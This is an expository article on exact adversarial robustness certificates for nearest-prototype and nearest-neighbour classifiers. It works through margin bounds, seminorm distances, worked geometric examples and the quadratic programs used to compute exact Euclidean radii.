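# Nearest-prototype and nearest-neighbour classifiers with exact robustness certificates

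## What are these classifiers, and what does a robustness certificate promise?

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by comparing it with stored, labelled examples. In the simplest version, the 1-NN rule, the input takes the label of the closest example. The k-nearest-neighbour rule (k-NN) takes the majority label among the k closest examples. A nearest-prototype classifier works like 1-NN, except that its stored points, called prototypes, need not come from the training data. A learning algorithm can place them wherever they classify well. Learning vector quantization (LVQ) is the main family of such algorithms. All these rules measure closeness with a decision distance, usually straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

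Nearest-prototype and nearest-neighbour classifiers label an input using only its distances to a finite list of points, so one can often calculate exactly how far the input must move before its label changes. For neural networks, this calculation is feasible only when the network is very small. The distance matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration below a stated size can make the classifier mislabel a given input.

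### Six points and two prototypes

Six training points lie in a plane. Three are circles, at (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4). Two are triangles well to the right, at (5, 1) and (6, 3), and a stray third triangle is among the circles, at (1, 2). A new input at (1, 1.5) is closest to the stray triangle, half a unit away, so 1-NN labels it a triangle. Its three closest neighbours are the stray triangle and two circles, so 3-NN labels it a circle.

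We can replace the six points with two prototypes, a circle at (0, 2) and a triangle at (4, 2), each at the average position of its class. The input is about 1.12 from the circle prototype and 3.04 from the triangle prototype, so the classifier again labels it a circle. The stray triangle still pulls its class average to the left, but it no longer has its own region of the plane.

The points equally far from the two prototypes form the vertical line x = 2, their bisector. With more prototypes, bisectors divide the plane into polygons called Voronoi cells, one around each prototype. Every point inside a cell is closer to that cell's prototype than to any other. The boundary between two classes consists of the cell walls that have a circle prototype on one side and a triangle prototype on the other. The geometry is the same for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which is a point in a space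 of 784 dimensions, but there the cells are polyhedra and their walls lie on hyperplanes.

LVQ differs from 1-NN in that it uses few prototypes and moves them during training. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, note that the amount of computation LVQ needs depends on the number of prototypes, which the designer usually fixes in advance. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, used 4,000 prototypes for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whereas 1-NN would have to keep all 60,000 training images.

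### From Fix and Hodges to margins

Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges described nearest-neighbour classification in a 1951 technical report for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced LVQ in the 1980s. For each training point in turn, his basic algorithm, LVQ1, finds the closest prototype and moves it a small fraction of the way towards the point if their labels agree, or the same amount away if they differ. In the picture above, the closest prototype to the stray triangle at (1, 2) is the circle prototype at (0, 2). With a step fraction of 0.05, this prototype moves away to (−0.05, 2), and the bisector shifts from x = 2 to x = 1.975.

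A later variant, LVQ2.1, pulls a prototype of the right class towards a training point and pushes one of the wrong class away whenever the point falls near the midplane between them. Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues (1992), in *LVQ_PAK*, the manual of their software package, advised users to run it only briefly and with small steps. Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (1995), explained why the prototypes drift apart without limit in longer runs. Each prototype moves by an amount proportional to its distance from the training point, and most training points lie closer to the right prototype than to the wrong one, so the push is stronger than the pull. Their remedy, GLVQ, derives the steps from a differentiable cost function that makes the pull stronger than the push. On printed Chinese characters, with 500 classes and one prototype for each, the error rate fell from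 0.11% with LVQ2.1 to 0.05% with GLVQ.

These methods were designed for accuracy, and so was the theory that came next. In *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* (2002), Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues distinguished two measures of how secure a classification is. The sample margin is the distance an input can move before it hits the decision boundary. The hypothesis margin is the distance the prototypes can move before the input's label changes. They judged the sample margin hard to compute and numerically unstable, since a small shift of the prototypes can change it dramatically. They therefore built their theory on the hypothesis margin, which is just half the difference between two distances, and derived from it a bound on the error rate for unseen data. The bound loosens as the number of prototypes grows, which suggests that a small set can be more accurate than 1-NN as well as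 faster.

As a side result, they proved that the hypothesis margin never exceeds the sample margin. The hypothesis margin can therefore serve as a robustness certificate, because it is easy to compute and is a lower bound on how far an adversary must move an input to change its predicted class. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) made this interpretation explicit and extended the proof to a much wider set of distances.

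### Measuring the size of a change

A certificate needs a measure of the alteration's size, called the threat norm. The alteration is a list of numbers δ, one per coordinate. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For δ = (3, −4), the three norms are 7, 5 and 4.

The gap is far wider in images. Shifting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), is a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 in all three norms. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can therefore flip the single pixel but cannot make the uniform shift, while one with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can make the shift but cannot flip the pixel. A radius therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its norm.

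The threat norm and the decision distance can differ. For example, a classifier may find the closest prototype by Euclidean distance while the adversary's perturbation is bounded in ℓ∞. Some combinations are much harder to analyse than others. For images, a box constraint also requires the altered pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. This restricts the adversary, so it can enlarge the safe radius but never shrink it.

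### Attacks, proofs and the exact radius

An adversarial perturbation of a correctly classified input is a change that makes the classifier give it another label. The exact radius is the size of the smallest one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, write it as a minimization. For an input z with true label y and a classifier f,

ε\*(z) = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(z + δ) ≠ y.

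If an input lands exactly on the boundary, where two classes tie, its classification counts as changed. Voráček and Hein set the radius to zero when the classifier already gets z wrong, since no perturbation is needed to cause an error.

Attacks give upper bounds on the exact radius, and certification methods give lower bounds. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label. If it finds one of size 1.4, the exact radius is at most 1.4, though a better attack might find a smaller one. If it finds nothing, the exact radius may still be tiny, because the search may have missed a perturbation that works. A certification method proves that every perturbation smaller than some r leaves the label unchanged. This r is called a certified radius. The exact radius is at least r, and may be much larger if the bound is loose.

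In the picture, suppose the input at (1, 1.5) really is a circle, and use the two prototypes. An attack that moves the input straight towards the triangle prototype crosses the bisector, x = 2, after about 1.01 units, which is an upper bound. The hypothesis margin gives a lower bound of 0.96. Moving directly to the right reaches the bisector after exactly 1 unit, and no shorter move can reach it, because the input starts at x = 1. A certificate is "exact" when, as here, the best attack and the best proof give the same number, so neither can be improved.

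Certified robust accuracy at size ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under a particular attack limited to size ε. If a classifier labels nine of ten inputs correctly, a proof covers six of them at ε = 1, and an attack of that size breaks two of the other three, then certified robust accuracy is 60% and empirical robust accuracy is 70%. The true robust accuracy is either 60% or 70%, depending on the one input that neither the proof nor the attack settled. Exact radii settle every input, so the two figures coincide.

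Empirical robustness figures can be far too high. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, report that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, on 49 published deterministic defences. Measured robust accuracy fell below the reported value in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. A certified figure can be too low but not too high, because no future attack can break a correct proof. Methods that give such guarantees also differ in speed. Saralajew and colleagues call exact methods "verification" and fast lower bounds "certification", and argue that it is unfair to compare the two on the size of the guarantee without also considering computing time.

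### Why exactness is rare

The exact radius is hard to compute for most modern neural networks. Many use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can determine whether such a network has an adversarial perturbation of a given size. The solver was tested on aircraft collision-avoidance networks that are tiny by current standards, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Trying several perturbation sizes gives lower and upper bounds on the radius, which for one input were 0.025 and 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm. For another input, the solver took 14,560 seconds, about four hours, to prove that no adversarial perturbation of size 0.1 existed.

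The same work proved that the general task, deciding whether some input and its output can satisfy a given set of linear conditions, is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a method that solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would yield such a method for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found one. The difficulty comes from the number of possible on-off patterns among the network's units. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) explains that once the pattern is fixed, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and those can be solved in polynomial time. But 300 units have 2^300 patterns. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with two layers. CoNP-hardness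 is the counterpart of NP-hardness for proving that no bad input exists.

Tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, have the same problem. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) shows this by translating 3-SAT into trees. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause involves three variables. Each clause becomes one small tree, and the trees add up to a positive number exactly when every clause holds. Finding an input that gets the other label, at any distance, is therefore as hard as 3-SAT. This is a worst-case result, and the paper leaves open the possibility that the ensembles people actually train are easy to attack.

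With Euclidean distance, the exact radius for 1-NN can be computed without constructing all the Voronoi cells of the stored points. Constructing them for n points in d dimensions takes time that grows roughly like n to the power d/2, which for a 784-pixel image means the 392nd power. The region where 1-NN gives a wrong label is a collection of cells, at most one for each stored point of another class, and each cell is convex with flat walls. Wang and colleagues showed that finding the shortest move into one such cell takes polynomial time. Repeating this for every stored point of another class and keeping the smallest answer gives the exact radius. The number of cells grows with the number of stored points, whereas the number of pieces in a ReLU network can grow exponentially with the number of units. Not all distance-based rules share this advantage. It weakens when several neighbours vote,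 and Voráček and Hein proved that computing the exact radius is NP-hard for several other pairings of decision distance and threat norm.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate of this kind covers changes to the test input, with the stored points held fixed. Someone who can write to the training set can change an input's 1-NN label more easily, by planting one mislabelled example right beside it. A certificate computed afterwards would be valid, but only for the corrupted classifier. By definition, the hypothesis margin tolerates small shifts of existing prototypes, but it does not protect against added, deleted or relabelled ones.

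Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness. At (1, 1.5), the 1-NN rule gives "triangle" and the two-prototype rule gives "circle". Provably, no move shorter than 0.5 changes the first label and no move shorter than 1 changes the second, yet at least one of them is wrong. Certified robust accuracy accounts for this on a test set by counting only correctly classified inputs. Once the classifier is in use, the true labels are unknown, so a large radius around a new input shows only that all inputs within that radius would get the same label.

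This work aims to give images with the same content the same label, but checking that directly would take a human judge. Voráček and Hein describe the norm ball as a proxy for that judgement, and pixel distances as a poor measure of how similar two images look. Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the side leaves it just as readable, but can change many pixels along the edges of the strokes and move the image well outside a certified ball.

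## Why does a difference of distances guarantee a safe radius?

Suppose an input lies 2 units from the closest prototype of its own class and 3 units from the closest prototype of any other class, so the classifier labels it correctly. An adversary then moves the input a distance r in any direction. The triangle inequality states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so this move changes the input's distance to each prototype by at most r.

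The new distance to the right-class prototype is at most 2 + r, because one could go back to the old position, a distance of r, and cover the old 2 units from there. The new distance to any wrong-class prototype is at least 3 − r. If it were smaller, the trip from the old position to that prototype by way of the new position would be shorter than 3 units, and no wrong-class prototype was that close. The label therefore holds as long as

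2 + r < 3 − r, that is, r < 0.5.

At r = 0.5 both distances could be 2.5, and a tie counts as a changed label. If d⁺ is the distance to the closest right-class prototype and d⁻ the distance to the closest wrong-class one, the certified radius is

(d⁻ − d⁺) / 2.

We halve the gap because one move can lengthen d⁺ and shorten d⁻ at the same time.

The formula uses only the closest right-class prototype and the closest wrong-class prototype, but the proof covers all prototypes. Wrong-class prototypes that started more than 3 units from the input are still more than 3 − r units away after the input moves by r. If another right-class prototype becomes the closest, the label doesn't change.

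The distance has to obey the triangle inequality, and squared Euclidean distance doesn't. Programs often leave out the square root, as Saralajew and colleagues did when training their Euclidean models, because squaring never changes which prototype is closest. But it does change the difference between the distances. For an input at 0 on a line, with the correct prototype at −2 and the incorrect one at 3, the squared distances are 4 and 9. Half their difference is 2.5, yet the label changes after a move of only 0.5. Taking the square roots before subtracting gives the correct radius, (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5.

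To certify a whole test set at size ε, Saralajew and colleagues count every input whose gap is at most 2ε as a possible error. That includes every misclassified input, since its gap is negative. The same distances therefore give both the ordinary accuracy and the certified robust accuracy for every ε.

### Moving the prototypes instead of the input

For Euclidean distance, half the difference between the distances is the hypothesis margin of Crammer and colleagues, which is how far the prototypes can move, with the input fixed, before the predicted class can change. They measured a change to the whole set by the largest distance any prototype moves, so each prototype can move in its own direction.

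Saralajew and colleagues proved in 2020 that the hypothesis margin equals half the gap for every distance that comes from a seminorm. By the triangle inequality, the label can't change if every prototype moves by less than half the gap. To show that the margin is no larger, they constructed the most damaging shift, which moves every right-class prototype directly away from the input and every wrong-class prototype directly towards it. With distances of 2 and 3, a shift of 0.5 makes both 2.5, and any larger shift changes the label.

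They then showed that the exact radius can't be smaller than the hypothesis margin. Moving the input one unit to the right changes all its distances exactly as moving every prototype one unit to the left would. So if a move of the input changes its label, shifting every prototype the same distance in the opposite direction changes it too. The exact radius can be larger than the hypothesis margin, because moving the input amounts to shifting all the prototypes by the same vector, whereas the hypothesis margin also allows for shifts that move each prototype in a different direction.

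Once the classifier has found the closest prototype of each class, it only has to subtract one distance from another and compare the result with 2ε to check the certificate. A program that looks up only the single nearest neighbour would also need to search for the closest point with a different label.

### Seminorms, and which changes they count

A seminorm assigns a size ‖x‖ to every vector x. Sizes are never negative, multiplying a vector by a number α multiplies its size by |α| (absolute homogeneity), and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes (the triangle inequality). The distance between two points is the size of their difference.

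The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are all seminorms. A seminorm is a norm only if it gives every nonzero vector a positive size. In the plane, the absolute value of the horizontal coordinate is a seminorm but not a norm, because it gives every vertical vector size zero. A classifier that measures distance this way never changes a point's label when the point moves vertically.

The certified radius is measured in the same distance the classifier uses to make decisions, which matters when the classifier learns that distance. Generalized Matrix LVQ (GMLVQ), a version of GLVQ, learns a matrix Q together with the prototypes and measures the distance from an input x to a prototype w as the Euclidean length of Q(x − w). If Q stretches one direction tenfold, a radius of 1 in this distance allows a Euclidean move of only 0.1 in that direction.

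*Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) compared GMLVQ with ordinary GLVQ on MNIST, using about a million parameters for each. GMLVQ labelled 93% of the test images correctly, but only 3% stayed correct under the most damaging of several attacks on each image, up to an ℓ2 size of 1.5. For GLVQ the figures were 95% and 68%. The later theory is consistent with this result, since a large margin in GMLVQ's learned seminorm need not be large in pixels. A radius can be converted from one norm to another, but the converted radius is often much smaller.

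*Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) applies the same reasoning to prototypes that each have their own matrix. Suppose that moving the input by one unit changes its distance to the winning prototype by at most L₁ and its distance to a competitor by at most L₂. The gap then shrinks by at most L₁ + L₂ per unit, so the safe radius against that competitor is the gap divided by L₁ + L₂. When both factors are 1, the radius is half the gap, as before. With a gap of 1 and factors of 1 and 3, it is 0.25. One has to check every competitor, because a farther but more sensitive one may overtake the winner sooner.

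### Distances between things that are not vectors

Saralajew and colleagues' proof moves prototypes along straight lines, so it needs a space where points can be added and scaled. Voráček and Hein showed that the triangle inequality is enough for the certificate to hold, and the proof at the start of this section is essentially theirs. It applies to any semi-metric, meaning a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Two different objects may be at distance zero. Semi-metrics include every distance given by a seminorm, and many others.

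Edit distance, for example, counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one word into another. Suppose a classifier has two prototypes with different labels, "plane" and "carpet". The input "planet" is one edit from "plane" and four from "carpet", so the certified radius is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Any single edit leaves the label unchanged, because the altered word is at most two edits from "plane" and at least three from "carpet". Words cannot be added or averaged, so the argument about sliding prototypes does not apply here.

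*COMPLEX* (2026) uses a related argument for persistence modules, which are algebraic summaries of the shape of data. It maps each module to a point and applies the 1-NN rule to the points. Suppose a new module lies at distance 1 from its nearest training example, and every training example with another label is at least 5 from that neighbour. By the triangle inequality, those other examples are at least 4 from the new module, so they are at least 3 farther away than its nearest neighbour. This bound doesn't require measuring the distance from the new module to each of those examples.

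### What "tight" means

Saralajew and colleagues call their bound tight, by which they mean that the half-gap equals the exact radius for some inputs. The half-gap could still be smaller than the exact radius for the average input.

Their proof places the input on a prototype, so d⁺ is zero and the half-gap is half the distance to the closest wrong-class prototype. The midpoint between the two is at that distance from the input and equally far from both prototypes. Another right-class prototype could lie closer to the midpoint and keep the label unchanged there, but not if the two are the closest pair of prototypes with different labels. Such a prototype would be closer to the wrong-class prototype than the input is, so it would have formed the closest pair instead. Every such classifier therefore has at least one input where the bound is exact.

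The bound can also be much smaller than the exact radius. Voráček and Hein give an example on a line, with the input at 0, a right-class prototype at 1 and a wrong-class prototype at 2. The bisector is at 1.5, so the exact radius is 1.5. The distances are 1 and 2, so the bound, which is half the gap between them, is 0.5. (Their appendix prints 1 for the bound, but their formula gives 0.5.) To reach the wrong class, an adversary has to move the input past the right-class prototype. Over the first unit of that move, both distances shrink equally, so the gap stays the same. The bound is smaller than the exact radius because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every step lengthens the distance to the right-class prototype and shortens the distance to the wrong-class one.

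Moving the right-class prototype from 1 to −1 leaves the distances at 1 and 2 and the half-gap at 0.5, but the bisector is now at 0.5, so the bound is exact. The two arrangements have the same pair of distances, but their exact radii differ by a factor of three. No formula that uses only d⁺ and d⁻ can therefore certify more than the half-gap, since it would be wrong for the second arrangement. A better bound has to use the positions of the prototypes relative to each other. On one MNIST classifier using Euclidean distance, Voráček and Hein found an average exact radius about five times the average half-gap.

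Khan and colleagues give the correct formula for the half-gap but wrongly describe it as half the distance from the input to the decision boundary. The half-gap is 0.5 in both arrangements, while half the distance to the boundary is 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

### Prototypes that are lines and planes

Simard, LeCun and Denker (1992), in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, proposed a distance that is insensitive to small amounts of any chosen transformation, so that a slightly shifted digit stays close to the original. As a digit is gradually shifted, its image traces a curve through the space of pixel values. Near the original image the curve is almost straight, so its tangent line approximates it well. If the distance is measured to this line instead of to the single image, small shifts add almost nothing to it.

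Crammer and colleagues suggested combining this tangent distance with LVQ. Generalized Tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) does this by making each prototype an affine subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that need not pass through the origin. It consists of all points t + Bθ, where t is one point on the subspace, the columns of the matrix B are m perpendicular directions of length 1, and θ is any list of m numbers. Training adjusts both t and B, so the directions follow the variation within a class and nobody has to choose the transformations beforehand. For MNIST, Saralajew and colleagues used ten subspaces per digit, each with 12 directions.

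The distance from an input x to such a prototype is the Euclidean distance to the closest point on it, which is t + BBᵀ(x − t). This distance doesn't change when x moves parallel to the subspace, so no single seminorm describes the distances to two subspaces that run in different directions. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treated every point on every subspace as an ordinary prototype with Euclidean distance. This gives the classifier infinitely many prototypes, which their theorem allows.

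One can also check the bound directly. Suppose p is the point on a subspace closest to the input, and the input then moves by r. Its distance to p grows by at most r, and its distance to the subspace is no larger than its distance to p, so its distance to the subspace also grows by at most r. Applying the same argument to the reverse move shows that this distance shrinks by at most r, which is all the original proof needs.

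In the plane, let the right-class prototype be the horizontal line at height 0 and the wrong-class prototype the one at height 5. An input at height 2 is at distance 2 from the first line and 3 from the second. Its certified radius of 0.5 is exact, because the boundary is at height 2.5. Moving the input sideways by any distance leaves its label unchanged, but the certificate covers only a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5.

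On MNIST, GTLVQ had a certified robust accuracy of 44.7% for ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 1.58, compared with 34.4% for GLVQ, and it used half as many parameters. However, Saralajew and colleagues trained the two models with different loss functions, so the subspaces may not account for the whole difference.

### Refusing to answer when the margin is small

When a classifier is in use, the true label of its input is unknown, but it can still compute half the difference between the input's distance to the closest prototype and its distance to the closest prototype with a different label. Saralajew and colleagues proposed that the classifier reject the input, giving no label, whenever this margin is no larger than a chosen ε.

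Suppose an adversary changes an image's label by moving the image a distance of at most ε. The original image has a different label and lies within ε of the altered one, so the altered image's exact radius is at most ε. Its margin is never larger than its exact radius, so the classifier rejects it. Saralajew and colleagues call this "perfect recall", where recall is the share of adversarial examples that a detector catches. The margin takes very little computation, so the check can run on every input in real time.

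To achieve perfect recall, the rule also rejects some clean images. With a GLVQ model that used ℓ∞ distance on MNIST, it rejected about 20% of the unaltered test images at ε = 0.3 and about 6% at ε = 0.1. Some of these rejections are useful, because the model would have given the wrong label. The model misclassifies 3.66% of the test images, and 20.58% are either misclassified or have a margin of at most 0.3. Correctly labelled images thus account for about 17 percentage points of the rejections at ε = 0.3. The remaining 3 points or so must be misclassified images, which suggests that the rule also catches most of the model's ordinary errors.

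The model had correctly labelled seven of the first ten images rejected at ε = 0.1. Four of those seven were 9s, and for three of the 9s the closest prototype of another class was a 4. For two of the three misclassified images, the second-closest class was the true class.

The guarantee covers only changes of size at most ε in the decision distance. An adversary who makes a larger change, or one that is small only in some other norm, may get past the check. An image also counts as adversarial here only if the change alters the classifier's own label. If the model already misclassifies the original image by a large margin, the check lets the error through whether or not the image is altered. Even with perfect recall, a rejection is weak evidence of an attack when attacks are rare, because nearly all the rejected images will be legitimate.

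An adversary can also use the check to block correct answers. A move of size ε can reduce the margin by up to ε, so an image is guaranteed its correct label under attack only if its original margin is more than 2ε. At ε = 0.3, the original margin must be above 0.6. If the prototypes, like the images, have pixel values between 0 and 1, no ℓ∞ distance exceeds 1 and no margin exceeds 0.5, so no image meets this condition.

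## How is the exact radius computed for Euclidean distance?

The two arrangements of prototypes on a line had the same half-gap but different exact radii. With Euclidean distance, the distance between the prototypes distinguishes the two cases.

### The distance to one bisector

Let z be the input, w_i a right-class prototype at distance a from it, and w_j a wrong-class prototype at distance b. Let D be the distance between the two prototypes. If the input moves by δ, its squared distances become

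‖z + δ − w_i‖² = a² + 2 δ·(z − w_i) + ‖δ‖²

‖z + δ − w_j‖² = b² + 2 δ·(z − w_j) + ‖δ‖²

Here the dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Both lines contain ‖δ‖², so it cancels when we compare them. The moved input is at least as close to w_j as to w_i exactly when

δ·(w_j − w_i) ≥ (b² − a²)/2.

This condition is linear in δ, which is why the bisector is flat. For a move of a given length, the left side is largest when δ points in the direction from w_i to w_j. The shortest move that reaches the bisector therefore goes in that direction, and its length is

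(b² − a²) / (2D).

Because b² − a² equals (b − a)(b + a), we can also write this distance as

(b − a)/2 × (a + b)/D.

The first factor is the half-gap for this pair of prototypes. The second is at least 1, because a + b is the distance from w_i to w_j through z, which can't be shorter than the direct distance D. It equals 1 only when z lies on the line segment between the prototypes.

In the first arrangement on the line, the prototypes are at 1 and 2, on the same side of the input, so D is 1, the second factor is 3, and the radius is 1.5. In the second arrangement, they are at −1 and 2, on opposite sides of the input, so D is 3, the second factor is 1, and the radius is 0.5.

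The factor is large when the prototypes are much closer to each other than to the input. For example, if the input is at (0, 0), the right-class prototype at (10, 0) and the wrong-class prototype at (10, 1), the distances are 10 and about 10.05, so the half-gap is only about 0.025. The bisector is the horizontal line at height 0.5, so its distance from the input is 0.5, about 20 times the half-gap.

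### Several prototypes in each class

With more prototypes, an adversary can choose which wrong-class prototype to aim for, but then has to get closer to it than to every right-class prototype. That means crossing all the bisectors between the chosen prototype and the right class. The move must be at least as long as the distance to the farthest of these bisectors, so for each w_j we take the maximum over i. The adversary will choose the easiest target, so we then take the minimum over j:

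exact radius ≥ min over j of max over i of (b_j² − a_i²) / (2D_ij).

Here a_i and b_j are the distances from the input to w_i and w_j, and D_ij is the distance between those two prototypes. If the input is closer to w_j than to some w_i, the formula gives a negative number for that pair, which we count as zero.

Voráček and Hein give the correct order of the two operations in their lemma, its proof and their conference slides, but one line in section 2.3 of their paper reverses the order, taking the maximum over wrong-class prototypes. Suppose the input is at 0 on a line, with one right-class prototype at −1 and wrong-class prototypes at 3 and 7. The bisectors are at 1 and 3. The correct bound is 1, but the reversed formula gives 3 and so would certify moves that change the label.

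The pairwise bound can still fall short of the exact radius. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the right-class prototypes are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the only wrong-class prototype is at (2, 0). The prototypes are at distances 1, 1 and 2 from the input, so the half-gap is 0.5. Each right-class prototype is √5, or about 2.236, from the wrong-class one, so each bisector is (4 − 1)/(2 × 2.236), or about 0.671, from the input, which is the pairwise bound.

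The point on the first bisector closest to the input is (0.6, −0.3). It is 1.43 from both (0, 1) and (2, 0), but 0.92 from the other right-class prototype, at (0, −1), so the label there is still correct. To change the label, the adversary has to reach a point beyond both bisectors. The closest such point is (0.75, 0), where the two bisectors cross and all three prototypes are 1.25 away. The exact radius is the distance from the input to this point, which is 0.75.

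This also suggests a test for whether the bound is already exact. Voráček and Hein take the pair of prototypes that determines the bound and find the point on the prototypes' bisector closest to the input. If no right-class prototype is closer to that point than the wrong-class one is, the point is an adversarial example. Its distance from the input equals the lower bound, so no smaller perturbation can change the prediction. In the example, the test fails because of the prototype at (0, −1). If we move that prototype to (0, −3), it is 2.77 from the bisector point (0.6, −0.3), the test succeeds, and the exact radius is 0.671.

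The distance to a single bisector has a closed form. Khan and colleagues write that the distance to the decision boundary of a nearest-prototype classifier does too. But when the nearest boundary point lies where several bisectors meet, those bisectors must first be identified, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of prototypes.

The pairwise bound can be arbitrarily far below the exact radius. For an input at (0, 0), a wrong-class prototype at (10, 0), and right-class prototypes at (9, 3) and (9, −3), the half-gap is 0.26 and the pairwise bound is 1.58, but the exact radius is 5. The right-class prototypes lie on either side of the line from the input to the wrong-class prototype, so the smallest successful perturbation moves the input exactly midway between them.

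### One quadratic program for each wrong-class prototype

Wang and colleagues found the exact radius without listing the combinations of bisectors. For a fixed wrong-class prototype w_j, they minimize ½‖δ‖² subject to

δ·(w_j − w_i) ≥ (b_j² − a_i²)/2 for every right-class prototype w_i.

This is a convex quadratic program because the quantity to minimize is quadratic and bowl-shaped, and the conditions are linear. Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1980 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time. Solving one program for every wrong-class prototype and keeping the shortest δ gives the exact radius and the adversarial example that attains it. For 1-NN, the prototypes are the training points.

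Each program has a solution, because an adversary can always move the input onto w_j. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the same observation about LVQ models. The only exception would be if a right-class prototype were also exactly at w_j, because the two would tie.

The conditions compare w_j only with right-class prototypes, so the solution may lie closer to another wrong-class prototype than to w_j. The label there is still wrong, so leaving out the comparisons among wrong-class prototypes makes the programs smaller without changing the final minimum.

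Wang and colleagues also corrected Sitawarin and Wagner's earlier claim that the smallest perturbation always lies on a straight line from the input to a training point of another class. If that were true, checking each of these lines would be enough to find the exact radius. In the example with prototypes at (10, 0) and (10, 1), moving straight towards the wrong-class prototype reaches the bisector at (5, 0.5) after 5.02 units, while moving straight up reaches it after 0.5. Placing the prototypes farther away can make the ratio of these two distances arbitrarily large.

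### Why any set of weights gives a certificate

In the example with the exact radius of 0.75, write the move as δ = (x, y). The two conditions are

2x − y ≥ 1.5 and 2x + y ≥ 1.5.

Adding the two conditions gives 4x ≥ 3, so x is at least 0.75, and any move that changes the label must be at least 0.75 long. The move (0.75, 0) satisfies both conditions, so the exact radius is 0.75.

The same argument works for any number of right-class prototypes. Multiply each condition by a weight λ_i that is zero or positive, and add them up. The sum is a single linear condition, v·δ ≥ c, where

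v = Σ λ_i (w_j − w_i) and c = Σ λ_i (b_j² − a_i²)/2.

Every move that satisfies all the original conditions also satisfies the combined condition, as long as no weight is negative, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. If c is positive, the move must be at least c/‖v‖ long, which is the distance from the input to the flat boundary of the combined condition. Putting all the weight on one right-class prototype gives the distance to a single bisector, so the pairwise bound is the simplest case.

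The search for the best weights is called the dual program. Wang and colleagues write it as

maximize c − ½‖v‖² over all λ ≥ 0.

The dual objective for any choice of weights is at most half the squared length of the shortest δ, and the two are equal at the best weights, provided no right-class prototype coincides with w_j. If a solver stops early, its current weights therefore still give a valid lower bound for that wrong-class prototype, though perhaps a loose one.

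An attack needs only one δ that meets the conditions for one wrong-class prototype. A certificate needs weights for every wrong-class prototype, and the smallest of the resulting bounds is the certified radius. A solver can refine both the attack and the certificate until the size of δ equals the certified radius, up to rounding error.

### Adjusting one weight at a time

Most weights in the best solution are zero. A right-class prototype gets a positive weight only if the optimal point lies on the bisector between that prototype and w_j. Wang and colleagues found that in 100 of the programs for MNIST, about 50 of some 7,600 weights were positive on average.

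They exploited this with greedy coordinate ascent. The method starts with all weights at zero, picks the weight that would raise the bound fastest, sets it to its best value while holding the others fixed, and repeats. In the example, the first step gives the pairwise bound of 0.671. Adjusting the second weight raises the bound to 0.722, and alternating between the two weights raises it further to 0.740 and 0.746. The limit is 0.75, and all of these values are valid certificates. In a test with a tenth of the MNIST training images, this solver was more than 60 times as fast as three standard solvers.

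One can also discard many weights before starting. If the input is already closer to w_j than to some right-class prototype, and the bisector between the two prototypes is farther away than the length of the optimal move, the move can't cross that bisector. The condition for that right-class prototype therefore holds, and its weight is zero. The length of the optimal move isn't known in advance, but it is at most the distance from the input to w_j, so the check can use that distance instead.

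### From 54,000 programs to two or three

For an MNIST test image, about 54,000 of the 60,000 training images belong to another class, and computing the 1-NN radius requires solving one program for each. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took about 20 seconds on a single program with 6,000 points. At that rate, one test image would take more than twelve days.

Almost all of these programs can be skipped, because only the smallest answer is needed. Suppose one program has already found an adversarial example at distance r. Another wrong-class point w_j can then be checked by computing the input's distance to the bisector between w_j and each of a few right-class points. If any of these distances exceeds r, reaching w_j's side takes a move longer than r, so the program for w_j can be skipped. Wang and colleagues found that eight right-class points were enough for this check.

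They also sorted the wrong-class points by distance from the input, since the closest ones usually give the shortest moves and so a small r early on. Screening left an average of 2.53 programs per test image with sorting and 25.49 without it. Without processing test images in parallel, each image took 8.3 seconds with sorting and 36.7 seconds without it.

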